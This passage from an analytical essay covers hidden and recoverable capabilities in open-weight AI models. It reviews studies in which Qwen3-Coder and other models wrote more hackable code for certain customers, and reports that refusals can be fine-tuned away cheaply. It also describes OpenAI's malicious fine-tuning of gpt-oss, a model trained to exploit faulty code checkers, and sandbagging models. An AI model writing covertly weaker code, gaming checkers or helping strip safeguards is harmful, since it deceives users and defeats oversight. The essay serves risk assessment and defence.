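A better-designed study of propensity appeared the same month. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes how the AI security company Hirundo tested Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight programming model from Alibaba. Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, which let users sign up, log in and store a secret, changing only the phrase that named the customer. An automatic test then ran known attacks on each app and counted it as hackable if any worked.

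*ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the share of hackable apps written by Alibaba's AI model as 70% for a US defence contractor and 59% for a Chinese one. This is a difference of 11 percentage points, or a relative increase of 19%. Finding this difference did not require fine-tuning the model or asking it for insecure code.

Hirundo built 190 apps for each contractor. If all of them counted, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

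√(0.70 × 0.30 / 190 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 190) ≈ 0.049

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 21 percentage points. If the customer's name had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 2.5% of the time. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A tester would need about 290 apps per contractor for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 11 points.

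The calculation assumes a single comparison, but Hirundo made several. It also reported that apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let users read each other's secrets. When the prompt included an instruction to write secure code, apps for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for a neutral customer. Correcting the first result for three comparisons raises its probability of arising by chance to about 7.5%, above the usual 5% threshold. The test with the security instruction used only 70 apps per prompt, so its estimate is less precise.

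All the apps were attempts at the same task. Building more of them gives a better estimate for that service, but doesn't show whether the same gap would appear in a payment system or a messaging app. Hirundo also counted apps that ran but failed some of the benchmark's functional checks, because excluding them would have removed most of what the model wrote. Some of the insecurity may therefore come from programs that were broken in other ways.

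Hirundo then edited the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reported that all three gaps disappeared. The company sells this kind of edit, so it had an interest in the result. With 190 apps per contractor, a measured gap of zero would still have a margin of error of about 10 points, and a drop from 11 points to zero would have a margin of about 14. The edit may have worked, but the sample is too small to establish that.

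Hirundo itself ran the model, which rules out interference by an API provider. Luria writes that the experiment proves the vulnerability is in the weights, but that doesn't show the developer intended it, because all of a model's behavior is in its weights, including unintended behavior. Luria's comparison with a sleeper agent, or triggered model, is also a poor fit. Qwen3-Coder wrote hackable apps for the Chinese contractor 59% of the time, so the American customer's name at most increased an already high rate.

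Earlier tests found similar differences, which makes a real effect more believable. In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen (2026) tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote code with more flaws when the user seemed to work for the US government. Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, about 130% compared with its code for a neutral user. Claude wrote more secure code for the seemingly governmental user. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five, so not every Chinese model shows the effect.

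The 130% and 19% figures are not directly comparable. Booz Allen counted flaws and compared the government with a neutral user, while Hirundo counted apps that an attack could break and compared two contractors. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* warns in its technical appendix that running a prompt once measures one sample rather than the model's behaviour. The same caution applies to any comparison that spreads a few thousand trials over many models, tasks and users.

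CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* had reported a related pattern in another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. According to Luria's summary, the model wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the request mentioned Tibet and 19% of the time when it did not.

None of these tests shows that anyone caused the difference deliberately. Booz Allen acknowledges that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and suggests that the training data and the methods used to steer the models' responses may be responsible. Models trained to respond differently to politically sensitive subjects might also write worse code when those subjects come up, without anyone intending it.

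## What recoverable capabilities mean for open weights and safety testing

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what the model could do after further training, because anyone who downloads the weights can train it. For this decision, it doesn't matter whether the training reveals a dangerous ability or teaches it. If modest training is enough for either, a test that only sends prompts to the model will understate the risk.

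*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats ordinary tests of inputs and outputs as a lower bound on the worst case, and calls testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. How much this matters for a particular model depends on what the fine-tuning would cost an attacker and what the attacker could use instead.

### Cost, skill and alternatives

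Let C(M, b) be the highest level of a dangerous ability that anyone could get out of model M with a training budget b. Prompting alone gives at most C(M, 0), and a larger budget can't lower the maximum, because an attacker doesn't have to spend it. A developer can assess absolute risk by asking whether C(M, b) is above a danger threshold, and marginal risk by asking how far it exceeds what the same attacker could get from models already available. If an existing model reaches 60 on some scale after training and the new one reaches 62, the marginal risk is small even if both scores are alarming.

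Removing a model's refusals takes little training. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports removing the safeguards from Llama models with only 51 training examples. It measures the effect by multiplying a model's accuracy on dangerous questions by the share of harmful requests the model complies with. A model with 60% accuracy that complies with 5% of requests has an effective capability of 3%. If training raises compliance to 95%, effective capability rises to 57%, although the model has learned nothing about the subject.

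The cost also seems low. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, Yong and colleagues spent $500 fine-tuning Kimi K2.5, and its refusals on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 5%. The $500 figure is second-hand but plausible, given that Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model for less than $100.

One skilled person can remove an open model's safeguards and publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. People have already done this with "uncensored" versions of many open models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and describes highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Lack of skill is a weaker barrier than it first appears, though, because users can download weights that someone else has altered.

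Training a model in a specialised dangerous skill is harder, because the attacker needs good data and a reliable way to score the results. Attackers can also use another open model, jailbreak a closed one, or split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and give those to a closed model. These alternatives reduce the marginal risk of a new open-weight release, though the provider of a closed model can still detect misuse and ban the user.

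### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, nearly a quarter of that total. This attacker has far more resources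 than someone who spends a few hundred dollars removing a model's refusals.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained separate versions for the two subjects:

- For biology, the model learned to search the web while reasoning. Its tasks came from public and internal biology datasets, and included lab protocols into which OpenAI's o3 model had inserted errors for it to find.
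- For cybersecurity, the model worked at a computer's command line on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which it had to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. It could also browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions.

They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. They also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

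### Results in biology and cybersecurity

The gains were larger in biology. On long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version did better than human experts. The released model already had most of the necessary knowledge, but a tester who sent it those questions through a plain API would have seen only refusals. The trained version did much worse at finding errors in lab work.

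| Biology test | Human comparison | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the human score | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the human score | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
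| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below the human score | Significantly better than all three |

Wallace and colleagues found the trained gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on practical know-how and behind it on the other three tests, but the model card ranks o3 first on practical know-how too. The paper used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card used the released one, which may explain the difference. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

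Training barely improved gpt-oss's performance in cybersecurity. On professional-level challenges that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the trained model scored three points lower than o3. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without help. The two documents disagree on whether any could do so with hints.

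Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. Web browsing also added little. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained the original model extensively on such skills.

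OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either subject. OpenAI also judged that existing open models came close to the trained version on most biology tests. Both conclusions contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates the risk that gpt-oss added. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss for the tests but hadn't trained the other models, and in most of its own biology tests it didn't give the other models a web browser either. They might have done better with the same training and web access.

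But small marginal risks can add up. If five releases in a row each raise the best open model's score by three points, the total gain is 15 points, though no single release looks like a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

Other open models have since passed o3 in general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on it, while o3 scores 147.3. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but an attacker in 2026 could probably start from an open model more capable than o3, the closed model OpenAI had used for comparison.

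### Why the test can't rule out better training

OpenAI's result is a much better lower bound on C(M, b) than prompting gives, but it is still a lower bound, because another team with the same budget might do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were fairly small. The cybersecurity tasks, for example, covered code-breaking puzzles well but included no real vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers. The researchers also used simple software around the model and didn't try adding back the dangerous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

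The researchers tried other ways of raising the cybersecurity score. They fine-tuned the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. No method added more than four points. Trying several methods makes the bound more convincing, especially when they share few weaknesses, but it can't prove that no other method would work. For example, none of the methods Le and colleagues tried recovered much of what their circuit-broken model could do.

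An attacker can also simply try more often. The usual pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, but attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways, so Wallace and colleagues fitted a modified formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is 1, the attempts are independent, and when it is smaller, each extra attempt adds less. If α were 0.5, for example, 367 attempts would help only as much as about 19 independent ones. The researchers estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws, but so many attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

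OpenAI's tests also didn't measure whether training could make gpt-oss write code backdoors. Writing a program with a hidden flaw is a different task from breaking into a system. EleutherAI taught gpt-oss-20b to exploit faulty code checkers with only a few hundred examples. A developer worried about sabotaged code would need to train the model to write backdoors and measure that skill separately.

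Training methods also keep improving after a release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. This concern weakens as newer open models overtake the released one, because an attacker would do better to start from a newer model. It is most serious for a release that stays ahead of other open models for a long time.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to critique an early draft and unpublished details of the training. The reviewers were the evaluation organisation METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. It added a new test of lab errors and more training data for finding them. It declined to use stronger software around the model in every test, because it expected little gain.

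### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by a length of time that depends on the test, so defenders have some time to prepare before a new capability becomes available without safeguards.

| Who measured | When | What they measured | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | About 4 months |
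| AISI | July 2026 | Individual cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity ability | 6–7 months |

The May figure is an average since January 2026 and corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in cybersecurity was narrowing. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares its figures for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the October estimate of six to seven months, which is for the later GLM-5.3, so it's unclear whether the gap has kept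 narrowing.

Researchers disagree about how well such tests reflect real ability. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag could be closer to eight months. The newsletter Interconnects objects that standard tests use simple set-ups, without the more elaborate software that companies train their models to work with.

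These figures also compare models mostly as their developers released them. AISI didn't use special methods to bring out more of the open models' abilities, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Malicious fine-tuning could shorten the lag in one subject without changing a model's general ability. After such fine-tuning, gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests less than four months after o3's launch.

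Even a model that trails the frontier can do serious damage. In late October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, one of the most capable open-weight models of 2026, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% on an exploit development benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never ran code of its choosing on the target. The leading closed models did so in 20 of 41 tasks on average.

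The agencies also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that had no active defenders. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45% for its true success rate.

The agencies don't report fine-tuning Kimi K3, so their results measure the model before anyone had tried to improve its hacking. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts produces some successes for reinforcement learning to reward, although each attempt on this network was long and expensive. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights.

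No developer of a leading 2026 open-weight model appears to have published a test as thorough as OpenAI's. Thinking Machines had outsiders test Inkling 2 Small before publishing its weights, but outside testing doesn't necessarily include malicious fine-tuning. A developer could run such tests privately, but competitors and the public would then have little way to judge them.

### Safeguards at training services and in the weights

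A company that offers fine-tuning without releasing the weights can check who its customers are, examine their training data and test the tuned model before anyone uses it. It can also stop a training run or withdraw the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) notes that some defences were designed for such services, where the provider also controls the later training. Someone who has downloaded the weights can choose the data, the method and the number of updates.

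Companies have not always controlled fine-tuning access well. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that the strongest models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered for fine-tuning complied with most harmful requests after FAR.AI fine-tuned them. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives less protection if the company sells fine-tuning access without effective checks.

Monitoring is especially difficult for code because a defender who trains a model to find vulnerabilities may use much the same data as an attacker, and legitimate research such as Gan's can look malicious. If a provider blocked every customer who rewarded flawed code, it would also block people testing safety measures. It could rely on customers' explanations instead, but it would need some way to check them, which is hard for a service like Tinker that may never see the scoring rule.

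Vetting customers also does little when the weights are public, because someone Tinker turned away could still train Qwen3-32B on rented machines, with more effort. Vetting matters more for closed models and for open ones so large that few people can train them on their own.

Developers can instead try to make the weights resist harmful training. *A Few Steps Further* measures such defences by harmful loss, which is low when the model predicts harmful answers well, and capability loss, which is low when it does well on general tasks. An attacker needs both to be low, so a defence can either keep the model from learning to comply or make it useless once it does. The paper's full title indicates that such defences erode when the attacker keeps training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise finds that existing safeguards typically fail against the full range of changes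 an attacker could make. For now, they seem more likely to make an attack harder than to prevent it.

### Training access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need some of the same access that makes open weights risky. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send prompts will miss problems they could find by examining or fine-tuning the model. In the auditing game, fine-tuning restored the full performance of every underperforming model, which supports the fine-tuning part of that argument.

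Some outside reviewers and testers now see more than a plain API shows, but they still don't choose how the model is trained. The reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss test saw the methods, and SecureBio tested a model that OpenAI had already tuned. For the Kimi K3 comparison, UK AISI and CAISI tested American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off. This removes filters as an obstacle but doesn't show what training could add.

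A developer could give evaluators training access without handing over the weights, through a service like Tinker. The developer would still have to trust the evaluator with a potentially dangerous model, and the evaluator would have to trust that the developer had run the training properly.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Fine-tuning easily recovers knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, but adding knowledge that the model never acquired should be harder. Developers can therefore filter dangerous texts out of the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

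In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and filtering didn't noticeably harm their general abilities. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so access to a web browser could restore some of the capability that filtering removed.

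OpenAI had less success with a milder filter. For gpt-oss, it removed some hazardous texts and roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced this way. The two models then did about equally well in biology. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a source still leaves many documents to learn from. It suggests that a filter has to remove nearly all of the relevant material to have much effect.

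Filtering would probably work much less well for flawed code than for dangerous biology. Dangerous biology includes specialised facts that most users never need, but a competent programmer has to recognise common mistakes to avoid them. A model that understands why a program should check a user's password also understands what would happen without the check. Public records of software repairs contain many examples of flawed programs alongside their corrected versions. Removing all these examples from the training data would probably make a model worse at finding bugs and more likely to write them by accident.

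Filtering the training data might still help with narrower skills. Developers could remove working malware, detailed accounts of attacks, or examples of deliberately disguised flaws. An attacker would then have to supply that material or have the model work it out through reinforcement learning. That could slow the attacker down, but a capable programming model would already have most of the necessary skills. Nobody appears to have tested such a filter against later training on code backdoors.

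### What rules and company policies require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation that reduces the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. The code lists fine-tuning among the suitable techniques, along with better prompts, tools and more computing time. Signatories must also at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing.

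For an open-weight model, that last requirement comes close to demanding malicious fine-tuning, because realistic attackers can train the model. But people can disagree about which attackers are realistic. A company that assumes an amateur with a laptop can justify a much weaker test than one that assumes a team with $1 million.

Companies differ on whether safety testing of open-weight models should include malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI holds that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning. Meta took a narrower view for Code World Model, the model that Wei and colleagues trained to insert and repair bugs. It left malicious fine-tuning out of its preparedness report because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

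That assumption is hard to defend, since an expert can share a tuned model with people who have no expertise. Meta's other argument, that Code World Model was weaker than existing open models, is more persuasive, provided those models would gain as much from training. Meta has since adopted a new policy, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* applies it to a model that outsiders can use only through Meta's services, so the risk of outsiders retraining it is a less immediate concern.

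### What open weights make possible

Judging an open model only by its worst case leaves out the benefits of releasing it, and AISI lists several. Users can run the model without sending data to its developer, and they can adapt it to their own tasks. No company can change or withdraw the model once they depend on it. Running an open model can also be much cheaper. For a simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens, AISI estimates a cost of $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Lower prices help defenders as well as attackers, and defenders can check a downloaded model for planted triggers with tools such as Microsoft's scanner.

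Much of the evidence on hidden capabilities also depends on open weights. Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models from open-weight ones, the auditing game did the same, and Gan trained an open Qwen model. AI companies could have done some of this work internally, but outsiders would have found it much harder to repeat or correct. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, relied mainly on open-weight models when they retested the claim that training on insecure code makes models broadly misaligned.
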